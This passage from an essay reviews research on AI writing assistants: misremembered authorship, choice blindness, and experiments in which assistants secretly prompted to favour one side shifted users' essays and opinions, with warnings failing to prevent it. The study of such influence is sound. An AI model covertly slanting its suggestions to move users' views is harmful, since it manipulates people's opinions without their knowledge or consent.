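On this model, people remembered the source of 39 per cent of the ideas they recognised and 62 per cent of the wordings. When they had to guess, they said "with AI" 43 per cent of the time for ideas and 60 per cent for wordings, so they leaned towards claiming the ideas as their own and disclaiming the wordings.

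These figures imply how often people should have been right about an AI's idea:

0.39 + (0.61 × 0.43) ≈ 0.65

The first term covers people who remember who wrote the sentence, and the second covers people who forget but guess correctly. Neither term depends on who wrote the sentence, so the model predicts about 65 per cent either way. But people were right 38 per cent of the time when they had written the sentence and 79 per cent when the AI had.

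The most likely explanation is that people who had forgotten where an idea came from assumed it had the same source as the wording. That guess is right only when one source supplied both. This explanation is an inference, because the researchers modelled ideas and wording separately and included no step for such a guess. They had tried modelling the two together, but that model didn't reproduce how closely people's answers about ideas and wording were linked. If the explanation is correct, the high scores for work from a single source overstate how much people remembered.

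The test also favoured wording over ideas, because it showed participants only the sentences. More than half said that style had helped them, including British or American spelling. Zindulka and colleagues doubt that this explains much, because people in other studies could identify AI-written text only 50 to 55 per cent of the time. But people may find it easier to tell AI text from their own writing than from a stranger's.

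People's confidence was a poor guide to their errors. They were almost as sure about the ideas they mostly got wrong as about those they nearly always got right, with average ratings of 80 and 85. For AI ideas they had put into their own words, they were slightly more confident when they were wrong than when they were right. They also said they remembered working on 39 per cent of the unseen sentences about problems they had tackled, though each contained a distinctive name.

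This is a problem for any rule that relies on people to report their use of AI. Zindulka and colleagues note that academic journals may ask authors to declare AI assistance with manuscripts drafted before the rule existed. Some authors will give false answers that they believe are true.

### Signing what one disowns

By contrast, people in Draxler and colleagues' postcard studies knew the AI had written the text and mostly thought it should belong to the AI, but they signed it anyway.

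In the first study, 30 people each produced four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. They wrote one themselves, and GPT-3, an early language model, wrote the other three. They changed up to 30 words of one of these, chose another from three options, and used the last unchanged. They then posted the cards on a blog-style site with a blank author field. For each of the three kinds of machine-written card, only six or seven of the 30 people mentioned the AI. Some participants received cards from a model trained on their own writing, but this made no detectable difference to how much they felt the cards were theirs.

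In the second study, 96 people received a finished card and chose its authors from a menu that included "AI", "GPT-3" and their own name, and 71 named the AI. The studies also differed in other ways, but offering a menu instead of a blank field probably had a large effect. Someone who leaves the AI out of a blank field may not have thought of it as a possible author. Several participants called it a tool, and one compared using it to using Word or Google Docs.

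A byline therefore shows rather little about whose text the signer feels it is. In the second study, the correlation between thinking the text should belong to the AI and naming it as an author was only 0.24. People also felt less ownership of cards that the researchers attributed to a human ghostwriter called Sasha than of cards attributed to the AI, although all the cards came from the same machine-written set.

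The same person could knowingly sign a machine's text today and remember it next year as their own.

### Writing more and feeling more ownership

People feel more ownership of a text if they put more into it. In *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024), participants wrote short stories either unaided or by giving a model a prompt of a set length. The prompts ranged from 3 to 150 words, according to *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025). The longer the prompt, the more the story felt like the participant's own. Participants' comments suggest that they thought harder about long prompts and contributed more of the plot.

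This could be because they supplied more of the words, ideas or work. In *Where Do I 'Add the Egg?'*, Carrera, Thomas-Mitchell and Wigdor (2025) interviewed 18 writers who had used AI co-writing systems and found that they distinguished between ownership of style, concept and effort. The writer in the example could claim most of the style and effort of her essay but less of the concept. Asking her only whether the essay feels like hers would combine all three.

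Feelings of ownership can also weaken during a session. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay with a chatbot and rate after each exchange how confident they were that they could finish it alone. For 83 of them, confidence fell by at least two points on a seven-point scale. Those 83 used more of the chatbot's wording and ideas than the 171 whose confidence held steady, and they reported less ownership of the essay and less control over writing it. The two groups started out about equally confident. But the study can't show whether losing confidence made people rely more on the chatbot or relying on it made them less confident.

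People's feelings therefore at least partly reflected what they had contributed. Park and colleagues asked at the end of the session, when participants could still remember what they had copied, whereas Zindulka and colleagues asked about individual ideas a week later. A writer may know roughly how much help she had and still be wrong about which ideas were hers.

### Defending a choice one never made

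Memory for a source normally fades over days. In experiments on choice blindness, people lose track of their own choices within seconds.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter handed participants the picture they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 pairs, he used a card trick to hand them the other picture instead.

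People noticed 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at once, and no more than 26 per cent when the count included every swap they later said they had suspected. They were no better at spotting a swap when the two faces were very different. They did better when they could look for as long as they liked, but still noticed no more than 27 per cent of the swaps at once.

They also explained the choices they hadn't made. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some mentioned features that only the substituted face had, which can't have been the reasons for the original choice. A few fit the original face instead. For example, one person looking at a picture of a solemn woman said they had chosen her for her smile.

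Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, used a similar trick with moral opinions, which people tend to care about more than which of two strangers is prettier. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. One statement was that governments should be forbidden from monitoring email and internet traffic on a large scale as a way to fight crime and terrorism. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements while leaving the ratings in place, and the experimenter asked people to read out some of their answers and explain them.

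People corrected 47 per cent of the reversed answers, and 69 per cent of people let at least one stand. Many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. Those who noticed a reversal assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

The more strongly people agreed or disagreed with a statement, the more likely they were to correct its reversal, though they still missed 31 per cent of the reversals of statements they had given the most extreme rating possible. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no more likely to correct reversals than anyone else.

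Lind, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Speakers’ acceptance of Real-Time Speech Exchange indicates that we use auditory feedback*, applied the idea to speech. Participants named the colours in which words appeared while listening to themselves through headphones. Occasionally, the equipment replaced what they had just said with a similar-sounding word in their own voice, such as "green" for "grey". Medical Xpress (2014) reports that the 78 participants detected only about a third of the well-timed exchanges. When they missed one and were asked what they had said, they often gave the word they had heard.

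Lind and colleagues conclude that people partly infer what they have said from hearing themselves say it. This is hard to reconcile with a simple comparator model, in which speakers should have noticed that the word in their headphones differed from the one they intended. The conclusion is closer to Wegner's view that people infer their own authorship from the available clues. Writers might similarly learn what they think partly by reading their own drafts, including the sentences they accepted from an AI.

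### Seeing the suggestion openly

These results support only limited conclusions about ordinary writing assistants. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped the response a person had picked when comparing AI outputs, but an ordinary writing assistant doesn't swap anything. The writer saw the sentence about lonely teenagers before she pressed the key, and that sentence went into her draft. If she later says that she chose to keep it, she is right, unlike the people in the face experiment, who were wrong about which picture they had chosen.

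Open suggestions also let people object without first having to uncover a trick. Three of the writers Bhat and colleagues interviewed found the assistant constantly intrusive. One felt it didn't reflect their opinions, another thought its suggestions were unoriginal, and the third disliked its style.

The writer may not have made an earlier choice that the suggestion contradicted. She had planned to write about her friends abroad, but she probably hadn't decided against writing about loneliness. If there was no mismatch, findings on choice blindness aren't evidence that she overlooked one.

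The experiments are more relevant to rewriting. Suppose a user asks a chatbot to polish a paragraph, and it changes a claim that social media "may add to" loneliness into a claim that it "causes" loneliness. The software has replaced a view the user had expressed with a different one. The user could compare the two versions but may only skim the new one for style. People who missed a complete reversal of their moral opinions might well miss a change this small.

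Choice blindness matters for ordinary suggestions mainly because of the explanations people gave. The writer may say she kept the sentence because she has always worried about teenagers. That could be true, but people give equally fluent reasons for choices they never made, so the fluency of her explanation is not evidence that it describes what happened.

### Whether a later yes shows an earlier choice

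On the reflective-endorsement view, the writer's answer the next day is evidence of how she would have responded at the time if she had known about the slant. That answer is good evidence only if people are much more likely to stand by what they really chose than by what they didn't choose.

If we assume that people always stand by their real choices, the choice blindness experiments give a rough estimate of how much more likely they are to endorse a real choice than a substitute. In the face experiment, people stood by at least 74 per cent of the substitutes, so they were at most 1.35 times as likely to endorse a face they had really chosen. The ratio is about 1.9 for the moral statements, where they let 53 per cent of the reversals stand, and about 3.2 for the most extreme ratings.

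If an answer is equally likely to be real or switched, and the person then endorses it, the chance that it is real rises to only about 57 per cent for faces, 65 per cent for moral opinions and 76 per cent for the most extreme moral opinions. These percentages don't apply directly to essays, but they suggest that a later endorsement is better evidence when the opinion is strong.

Endorsing something can also change what a person prefers. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, note earlier findings that people come to like a substituted option more within seconds of accepting it. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues reported in 2018 that false feedback about people's political answers could shift their attitudes beyond the experimental session. If accepting a suggestion has a similar effect, a writer may later stand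 by a sentence partly because she kept it. Her endorsement would be sincere, but it would not be independent evidence about her earlier choice.

It could still count as a new decision to leave the essay up, but not as permission for what happened the day before.

The replay described earlier would solve part of the problem by showing the writer where each sentence came from, so she would not have to rely on memory. To test how much her endorsements reveal, the software could first show her an unlabeled mix of the suggestions she kept and those she rejected, and ask which ones she stands by. This involves no deception. If she endorses the rejected suggestions nearly as often as the ones she kept, her approval of the sentence about lonely teenagers is very weak evidence of why it is in her essay.

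## Whether writers notice when an assistant moves their opinions

The writer may remember that the assistant supplied the sentence about lonely teenagers and still not know that most of its suggestions criticised social media. She may also not know that she now thinks worse of social media than she did before she started writing. If she notices the slant, she might assume it had no effect on her. She might also realise that she has changed her mind without noticing the slant, and attribute the change to having thought the question through.

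The unnoticed-influence view needs evidence that writers often fail to notice an assistant's slant and that their opinions shift because of it. If writers usually notice the slant, the view applies to few of them, and if their opinions hardly change, they had little to consent to.

### The social media experiment

The essay question in the example comes from an experiment on this, reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 people in the US to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had a GPT-3 assistant that the researchers had set up to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad.

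The slant came from hidden instructions. Each time the software requested a suggestion, it added a line before the draft asking the model to explain why social media is good, or why it is bad. The model still followed writers who argued firmly for the other side, so the software also inserted an instruction just before the writer's latest sentence. With both in place, 86 per cent of the complete sentences the assistant offered took the intended side, compared with 62 per cent of its suggestions for finishing a sentence the writer had begun.

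Another 500 people labelled the opinions in the essays, sentence by sentence. People with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as unassisted writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had almost the same effect in the other direction. The effect was about half a standard deviation (d = 0.5). Haste explained some of it, since the effect was largest among people who finished in under 160 seconds, but d was still 0.34 among those who took four to six minutes.

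People might argue for something in an essay without coming to believe it, so the researchers also asked afterwards whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written without help, 35 per cent said yes, compared with 45 per cent of those who had used the favourable assistant. The effect was 0.22 standard deviations for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. An effect of 0.22 means that a random person from the favourable-assistant group would have a more favourable opinion than a random person from the unassisted group about 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the assistant had no effect.

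Jakesch and colleagues waited until the end of the study to ask what people had thought before it started, because stating a view beforehand might have committed people to it. The assistants had affected these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. The researchers treat this as a flaw in their measure of earlier opinions. They had assigned people to groups at random, so the groups should have started out with much the same views. Most likely, some people remembered having always held an opinion they had just acquired, much as people in the source-memory study remembered the chatbot's ideas as their own.

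### What the awareness questions measured

To find out whether people had noticed the slant, Jakesch and colleagues asked them whether the suggestions were "reasonable and balanced". Only 10 per cent disagreed when the suggestions supported their own opinion. When the suggestions opposed it, 30 per cent disagreed, but more than half still agreed they were reasonable and balanced.

The researchers also asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" people's thinking and argument. Here the pattern was reversed, with about 34 per cent saying yes when the assistant's suggestions matched their view and about 20 per cent when they didn't. People also accepted more suggestions from an assistant they agreed with, which helps explain the difference.

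Neither question measures awareness very well. The first asks about two things at once, and suggestions can be reasonable without being balanced. One writer Bhat and colleagues interviewed had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because, "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". That writer had noticed which way the suggestions leaned and might well have called them reasonable anyway. The 10 per cent figure could therefore be too low.

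The second question has a different problem, because many who denied being influenced may have been right. The ten-point difference in the survey means at least one person in ten gave an answer they would not otherwise have given. More may have changed their answers, but nothing shows that most did. The 20 to 34 per cent who said the assistant had influenced them may include most of those whose opinions moved. Denials about the essays are harder to believe, because the assistant changed what people wrote much more than what they thought.

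The division into people who agreed with the assistant and people who didn't is also unreliable, because it depends on the opinions people remembered having, which the assistants had affected. Someone the assistant persuaded could be counted as having agreed with it from the start. Their failure to notice any imbalance would then look like people's usual failure to notice it when they hear their own views repeated.

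In a better test, the researchers would tell people at the end that every assistant favoured one side, and pay them for correctly guessing which side theirs had favoured. If they did little better than chance, they had really missed the slant. The researchers could also ask people who had used a balanced assistant the same questions, because some of them would probably complain of imbalance too.

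Most people who had just read a series of one-sided suggestions raised no objection when asked directly, and only about 14 per cent thought the experiment might be about the assistant's effect on opinions. So most probably hadn't given the slant much thought. It is much less clear how many were wrong about whether the assistant had changed their opinions.

### More topics and an earlier measurement

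Social media was a convenient topic because people have mixed views about it and are willing to think it over. Opinions on the death penalty might be harder to change. According to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), the team got a similar result when it repeated the experiment on a different topic. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and four colleagues reported two more experiments, with 2,582 people in all, in *Science Advances* in March 2026.

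*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. One group had no help. A second had a GPT-3.5 assistant that offered phrases of about 24 words in favour of testing. A third read a fixed list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to disguise its purpose.

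On a scale from 1 ("no") to 5 ("yes"), with 3 for "not sure", people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. An average difference of about that size would result if half of the people using the assistant moved one step toward its position. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list of arguments.

The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote anything, which the 2023 experiment had not done. The researchers assigned each person to write about the death penalty, voting by people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, which now ran on GPT-4, leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who used it moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while people who wrote without it didn't move.

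Again, most people seemed unaware of the slant. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three-quarters of participants given the assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". The wording is the same as in 2023, so this figure has the same weakness.

About 30 per cent of the people with an assistant in the first experiment accepted none of its words, and their opinions also differed from those of unassisted writers. This matters for the acceptance view because these people did nothing that could count as agreeing to what the assistant wrote. The comparison is less secure than the main one because the researchers decided who got an assistant, but the writers decided whether to use its text, and people who refuse every suggestion may differ from others in many ways. They probably include more opponents of testing, though, which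 would make a shift towards testing harder to find.

### The warnings

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected people to resist the assistant's bias if they knew about it. In the second experiment, they warned some people about the bias before they started writing and told others right after they finished. Neither message significantly reduced the shift in people's opinions.

The messages were fairly weak. A passage from the article, quoted in the design blog Unsung's post *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted*, compares them to the brief, general notice under ChatGPT's text box that the chatbot can make mistakes. Most people have learned to ignore such notices. A writer who reads that an assistant may be biased also has to work out the direction of the bias before she can correct for it. The experiment divided 1,097 people among several conditions, so it could have missed a modest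 benefit from the messages.

The result shows that a general notice isn't enough to protect people's opinions, but a specific one might do better. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the team wonders whether warnings need to appear while people write, next to the biased suggestions.

### Watching writers react

Surveys taken after the writing can't show how the influence happens. Bhat and colleagues tried to find out by interviewing 19 people immediately after they had written with a slanted assistant. The interviewer played back each session, paused when a suggestion appeared and asked what the writer had been thinking at that moment. From the answers, the researchers built a model of what they call reactive writing, which has three stages:

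1. Attention capture. The writer pauses to think, a suggestion appears, and she starts reading instead. One writer said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading."
2. Agreement-governed inclusion. She asks herself whether she agrees with the suggestion, which is easier than asking what she thinks. The bar is often low. Some writers kept sentences merely because they didn't contradict anything else in the essay.
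3. Post-hoc personalisation. She makes the idea her own by rewording it or adding an example from her life. One writer cut the word "overall" from the claim that social media is good for society overall, because they weren't sure that it was, but went on working within the sentence the assistant had provided.

In the running example, the two sentences about the nephew belong to the third stage.

The model may also explain why people feel free while this is happening. One writer saw in the replay that they had moved away from their original neutral position, but didn't mind, explaining that "if I disagreed with it, I could take it back." They could have taken back any sentence, but they were one of the two writers who had stopped reading every suggestion to the end before accepting it. Even a careful reader can move a long way through a series of suggestions without disagreeing with any single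 sentence.

Other writers did notice. One remarked on how positive the suggestions were and decided not to use them, and another found a suggestion more negative than they wanted to be. A third said a suggestion had more or less convinced them that the drawbacks were greater, and that they then thought less about the benefits. These writers described the influence while watching the replay, before anyone had told them about the slant. It is less clear how much they had noticed while writing, and the choice blindness experiments are a reason not to fully trust their explanations.

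### Counting topics

Bhat and colleagues also looked for signs of reactive writing in the logs of 1,291 writing sessions. They used language models to sort the suggestions and the text into 20 topics, such as "loneliness and isolation", and checked how often people wrote about the topics the assistant had raised.

If a writer saw at least one suggestion on a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in her essay were 3.97 times as high. In the words people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. If a topic would otherwise appear in 10 per cent of essays, the first increase would raise that to about 31 per cent and the second to about 15 per cent. Writers also typed about two more words of their own on a topic for each extra suggestion about it.

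This is the best evidence that an assistant's influence extends beyond the text people accept, but it has two important limits. First, the sessions come from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, so the analysis looks more closely at the same people and is not an independent replication. Second, the assistant's suggestions continued whatever the writer had just typed. Someone who begins a sentence about loneliness is likely to get a suggestion about loneliness, and would have written about it regardless. Part of the correlation therefore reflects the writer's influence on the suggestions, and the figures of 3.97 and 1.65 probably exaggerate the assistant's influence. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their work is "not strictly causal".

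Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids the second problem. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people without an assistant did. The groups should have had similar plans on average, so the writers' own plans can't explain the difference. Addiction and distraction, for example, made up 18.6 per cent of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5 per cent of the text in that group's essays. About half of that text was in the writers' own words.

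### Why writing with an assistant might change an opinion

Jakesch and colleagues doubt that the assistant swayed people only by telling them things they hadn't thought of. They would expect arguments to persuade people gradually, but the essays leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence, and the effect didn't grow as people wrote. If new arguments were the whole explanation, there might be little to worry about, since people who change their minds on hearing them do so for good reasons.

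The later study's list of arguments was a more direct test. Its weaker effect suggests that information isn't the whole explanation, but the two groups differed in more than whether they wrote alongside the AI. People read a list once before they start, whereas suggestions keep arriving when they are looking for something to write.

The researchers' interpretation of the comparison changed over time. An early version of their paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concluded only that the additional information couldn't fully explain the effect. A later preprint, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, attributed part of the effect to people incorporating biased views into their own writing. The published abstract, reproduced in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users’ attitudes on societal issues;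 Synthetic Sources?*, more cautiously concludes that the suggestions don't work only by making biased information easier to bring to mind.

Another possibility is that people defer to the assistant as they might to an expert. In the 2023 experiment, 84 per cent of people called it knowledgeable when it agreed with them, and only 15 per cent said it wasn't knowledgeable when it disagreed. One interviewed writer thought its vocabulary made it sound like somebody who had researched the subject. But few of the 2023 participants' comments suggested that they felt obliged to go along with it.

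Defaults probably explain part of the effect on the essays. People tend to keep whatever option is already in place, and keeping a finished sentence at the cursor takes less effort than replacing it. One of the interviewed writers called the suggestions "more like a default". This explains how the words get into the draft, but it doesn't alone explain why people later agree with them.

Self-persuasion could fill that gap. Psychologists have found that people are often more influenced by arguments they produce or develop themselves than by arguments they hear from others. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion work out what they think from what they have done, so the writer would read her own essay and conclude that she must be rather critical of social media. According to cognitive dissonance theory, she would feel uneasy about having written something she didn't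 believe and adjust her belief to match. A third explanation is biased scanning, in which writing about the harms of social media makes those harms easier to recall when someone asks her opinion a few minutes later. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

Self-persuasion could still explain why opinions shifted among people who accepted none of the assistant's suggestions, since they may have put its ideas in their own words or argued with them at length. It is a weaker explanation if they ignored the suggestions completely, because then just reading them would have to be enough to shift their opinions.

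Bhat and colleagues add a comparison with agenda setting, a theory about the news media. By covering immigration every day, newspapers can persuade readers that it is an important issue, even if they have limited power over what readers think about it. Similarly, an assistant that keeps mentioning loneliness can change a writer's opinion of social media without convincing her of anything she disputes. She may already believe that social media makes some teenagers lonely and that it helps people stay in touch with friends abroad. Her overall verdict can change just because she has spent four minutes on the first belief and none on the second. Naaman told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before he turns to an AI, which should help against this kind of influence in particular.

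The reason a writer's opinion moved matters for consent. If she learned a new fact about teenagers, she can say why she changed her mind, and her reason doesn't depend on where she learned it. If agenda setting moved her opinion, each of her reasons may be sound, and she may stand by each one, but the balance between them reflects the assistant's slant. She is unlikely to discover this by checking her sentences one at a time.

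### Other teams and other tasks

Jakesch, Bhat and Naaman worked on all three studies, so evidence from other groups is especially useful.

Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026), in *Contaminated Collaboration*, asked 123 undergraduates to write a career plan for a fictional graduate based on a biography. Each biography had male and female versions that differed only in the name and pronouns. Some students wrote alone, some used a chatbot instructed to ignore gender stereotypes, and some used one instructed to follow them. The researchers measured what share of the sentences in each plan described the graduate as independent and ambitious rather than warm and cooperative.

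With the biased chatbot, that share was 24 percentage points higher in essays about men than in essays about women. The gap was 12 points for students who wrote alone and 3 for those with the neutral chatbot. The biased chatbot widened the gap by making the women sound less ambitious, and it hardly affected how students described the men. Each combination of chatbot and gender had only about 20 essays, so the exact figures are uncertain. The experiment also measured what students wrote about somebody else, and their own beliefs may not have changed.

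An assistant's slant doesn't always carry over into people's writing. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Wambsganss and colleagues that found no gender bias in students' peer reviews written with an AI, but the AI's suggestions weren't measurably biased either. More informatively, Baumler and Daumé (2026) found that people's stories stayed stereotypical even when the assistant suggested words that went against the stereotype. Writers' own habits can evidently outweigh an assistant's slant, at least when the suggestions are single words.

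An AI's preferences can have a very large effect on experts' decisions. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists in causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis there were two defensible options, and the researchers tossed a coin to decide which one the agent would make the best honest case for. The specialists chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The agent's preference also made them much more likely to abandon a side they had already taken. Its effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 percentage points, and not statistically significant.

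Afterwards, most of the specialists remembered their decisions accurately, and more than half said that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77 per cent repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent. They knew it had advised them, whereas a writer might not notice the slant of autocomplete. But they couldn't know that the agent would have argued just as well for the other option if the coin had landed differently.

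In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that heavy users of ordinary models that nobody had slanted more often said the result wasn't in their own voice. People may notice a sentence that doesn't sound like them more readily than a missing topic.

### Which condition of consent the shift affects

In these experiments, a single session with a strongly slanted assistant led at least one person in ten to change their answer about social media, or moved people about half a point on a five-point scale. Jakesch and colleagues thought their participants' shift was probably temporary and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising.

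Everyday writing tools could shift opinions less than these assistants did, since few products argue for one side as consistently, or more, since people use them for years rather than four minutes. None of the experiments followed people for weeks afterwards, so nobody knows whether the shifts fade or add up. Small shifts could also matter politically. Naaman points out that changing 20,000 votes in Pennsylvania might decide an election. But that is a worry about society, and it would remain even if every user had consented.

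The obvious problem for an individual's consent is a failure of understanding. Participants were giving their own opinions, and most seem not to have recognised the assistant's slant, which was material to that. On Bromwich and Millum's account, the researchers' failure to disclose the slant is what counts, so doubts about the awareness questions do little to weaken the case that consent failed.

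The warned participants knew in general terms that the assistant was biased, yet their opinions moved about as much as other people's. A warning would have solved the problem if it were only a lack of understanding, so this result suggests that absence of control may be in doubt as well. Saghai's test is whether a person could resist an influence without much effort, and the warned participants apparently didn't resist this one. However, they may not have tried, and the warning was too vague to help them much.

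The result also bears on whether the influence is covert in Colburn's sense, meaning that it would stop working if people knew about it. If a clear warning had no effect, the influence wouldn't be covert, though it might still be hard to resist. The reflective-endorsement view is similarly hard to apply to the people who learned of the bias only afterwards. They kept their new opinions, but this could be because they reconsidered and endorsed them, or just because one general message didn't prompt anyone to reconsider.

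People can consent to effects they can't resist. A patient who takes a sedative can't stay alert by trying, but she has agreed to the drowsiness if her doctor told her about it and she could have refused the drug. For a writer, the equivalent would be a notice before the first suggestion that says which side the assistant favours, and a way to turn the assistant off. The notice should also say that people who knew about an assistant's bias changed their opinions about as much as people who didn't, because she may otherwise reasonably assume that reading it will protect her.

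## Whether warnings, labels and extra steps change what users accept

A notice that tells writers which side an assistant favours helps only if they act on it. Researchers have tested similar notices on a related problem called distortion. *Measuring and mitigating persona distortions from AI writing assistance* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) defines this as a systematic difference between how readers see a writer through AI-assisted text and how they see her through text she wrote alone. For instance, the essay's writer might mildly dislike social media but sound as though she wanted to ban it.

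### Paragraphs that writers preferred to their own

In the main study, 1,501 UK adults each gave their opinion on three political proposals, such as compulsory COVID-19 vaccination. For each, they rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. One of three chatbots then produced another paragraph from the rating, the list or the finished paragraph. The researchers asked participants to edit the chatbot's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then say which version they would rather use to explain that opinion to someone.

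Writers edited only 23 per cent of the AI paragraphs, mostly very lightly. They preferred the AI version in 63.0 per cent of cases and their own in 15.7 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. Convenience can't explain much of this preference, because they had already written their own paragraphs. In about half of the cases where they preferred the AI version, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

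More than 10,000 other people then rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had produced some of them. The main analysis left out AI paragraphs that writers had liked less than their own, since those writers would probably not have used them. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted text made its writers seem about 23 points more informative, 9 points clearer, 7 points more confident and a little over 4 points more extreme in their political opinions. The effects were smaller, but still present, when the chatbot had the writer's full paragraph to work from.

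About 69 per cent of writers had said they didn't want to seem more extreme, rating their tolerance for it below the neutral midpoint of 50. The average rating across all writers was 35.0, compared with 80.8 for seeming clearer.

Writers thought the AI paragraphs reflected their opinions better, yet those paragraphs gave readers a less accurate impression of the writers, judged against what the writers had said about themselves. Both can happen because a paragraph can set out a writer's reasons better than she did and still make her sound surer than she is. The writer mainly checks whether the reasons are hers, while readers also form an impression of her.

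The writers' behaviour may not contradict their stated wishes either. A shift of a little over 4 points is small, and the question about tolerance didn't include a size. Someone who dislikes the idea of seeming more extreme might not mind a shift of this size.

### Warnings that named the distortion

In a second study, Röttger and colleagues tested whether writers would behave differently if they knew what AI tends to do. They gave 669 new writers the same task and showed most of them a pop-up warning, which those writers had to dismiss before they could edit the AI paragraph and again before they chose between the two versions.

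The researchers randomly assigned participants to see one of three warnings or, as a control, none. The first mentioned that AI tends to make people seem more extreme and less open to changing their minds, the two effects that writers in the first study had disliked most. The second mentioned two effects those writers had welcomed, and the third mentioned all four.

None of the warnings had a statistically significant effect on how often writers edited the AI paragraphs or preferred them to their own. In the control group, writers edited 23.1 per cent of the AI paragraphs and preferred 57.8 per cent to their own.

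With about 160 writers in each group judging three paragraphs apiece, the study could easily have missed a change of six or seven percentage points in their preferences. The researchers also didn't ask readers to rate these paragraphs, so they could have missed warned writers making better edits without making more of them. But writers made so few edits that this can't have changed the overall result much.

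This result agrees with the earlier finding that warnings about a biased assistant didn't protect people's opinions. But the warnings here were more specific, and they were about a problem a writer could in principle fix by changing a few words.

### Why the warnings might have failed

People keep AI text that distorts them in ways they dislike, and telling them that AI does this made no difference. Röttger and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that people keep the text because they don't know about the distortion. The other explanation they consider is that people accept it in exchange for clearer writing.

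Some evidence suggests a trade-off. The effects that writers minded least were generally the largest, so by their own standards they gained much more than they lost. In a later study, an intervention that made the AI paragraphs less extreme also made writers less likely to prefer them.

However, a writer who knowingly gave up some accuracy for clarity would probably not say that the AI paragraph reflected her opinion better. And if people were weighing costs against benefits, a warning that mentioned only costs should have put off at least a few who were nearly undecided. The study found no such effect, though it may have been too small to detect one.

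Another possibility is that people know AI can distort their writing but can't see it in their own paragraph. A writer knows how strongly she holds an opinion, and she reads the paragraph with that in mind. She believes the pop-up's warning that AI "tends to" make opinions seem more extreme, but she finds nothing she disagrees with and leaves the paragraph alone. Similarly, the interviewed writers checked whether they agreed with each suggestion without considering the suggestions' combined effect. Failing to see the distortion would explain both why people edited so little and why they thought the AI text reflected them well.

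The warning may also have been too vague. It was more specific than a notice that chatbots can make mistakes, because it gave the direction of the distortion, but it didn't say how large the effect was or which phrases caused it. Although people had to click on it twice, they may have dismissed it as automatically as they dismiss cookie notices.

The evidence best fits the idea that writers can't see the distortion in their own text, but the study can't rule out that they knowingly accepted it as a trade-off or that the warning was too vague. Writers who can't see the distortion have authorised text without understanding how it presents them, despite the warning, while those who accept a trade-off do understand what they are authorising. If the warning was too vague, a more specific one might be enough.

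### Showing writers how readers saw them

The obvious way to separate these explanations is to show each writer how readers saw her own text, but researchers don't seem to have tried it. The experiment could work as follows:

1. Each writer rates her support for a proposal, writes a paragraph and edits an AI version until she is satisfied.
2. Readers who don't know which version is which rate both.
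3. A few days later, the writer sees the results. She might learn that she had put her own support at 70, that readers of her paragraph had put it at 72, and that readers of the AI version had put it at 81.
4. She can edit the AI version again, and then chooses between the two once more.
5. New readers rate the version she chooses.

Other writers would get the same delay and second chance, but would see either no results, a general warning, or average results for other people. If writers are accepting a trade-off, those who see their own results should mostly keep the AI version as it is. If they can't see the distortion, their own results should lead them to tone the paragraph down, while averages for other people should make little difference. If the original warning was too vague, the averages should also lead them to tone it down.

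The experiment would need many readers. In the first study, about ten people rated each paragraph, and their ratings of how confident a writer seemed had a standard deviation of more than 20 points. Chance alone could shift the difference between two averages of ten such ratings by eight or ten points, which is more than the average effect of the AI. If a writer were told that she seemed nine points more extreme, that difference would often be noise. The researchers could recruit a hundred or more readers for each paragraph, or combine the results for several paragraphs by the same writer.

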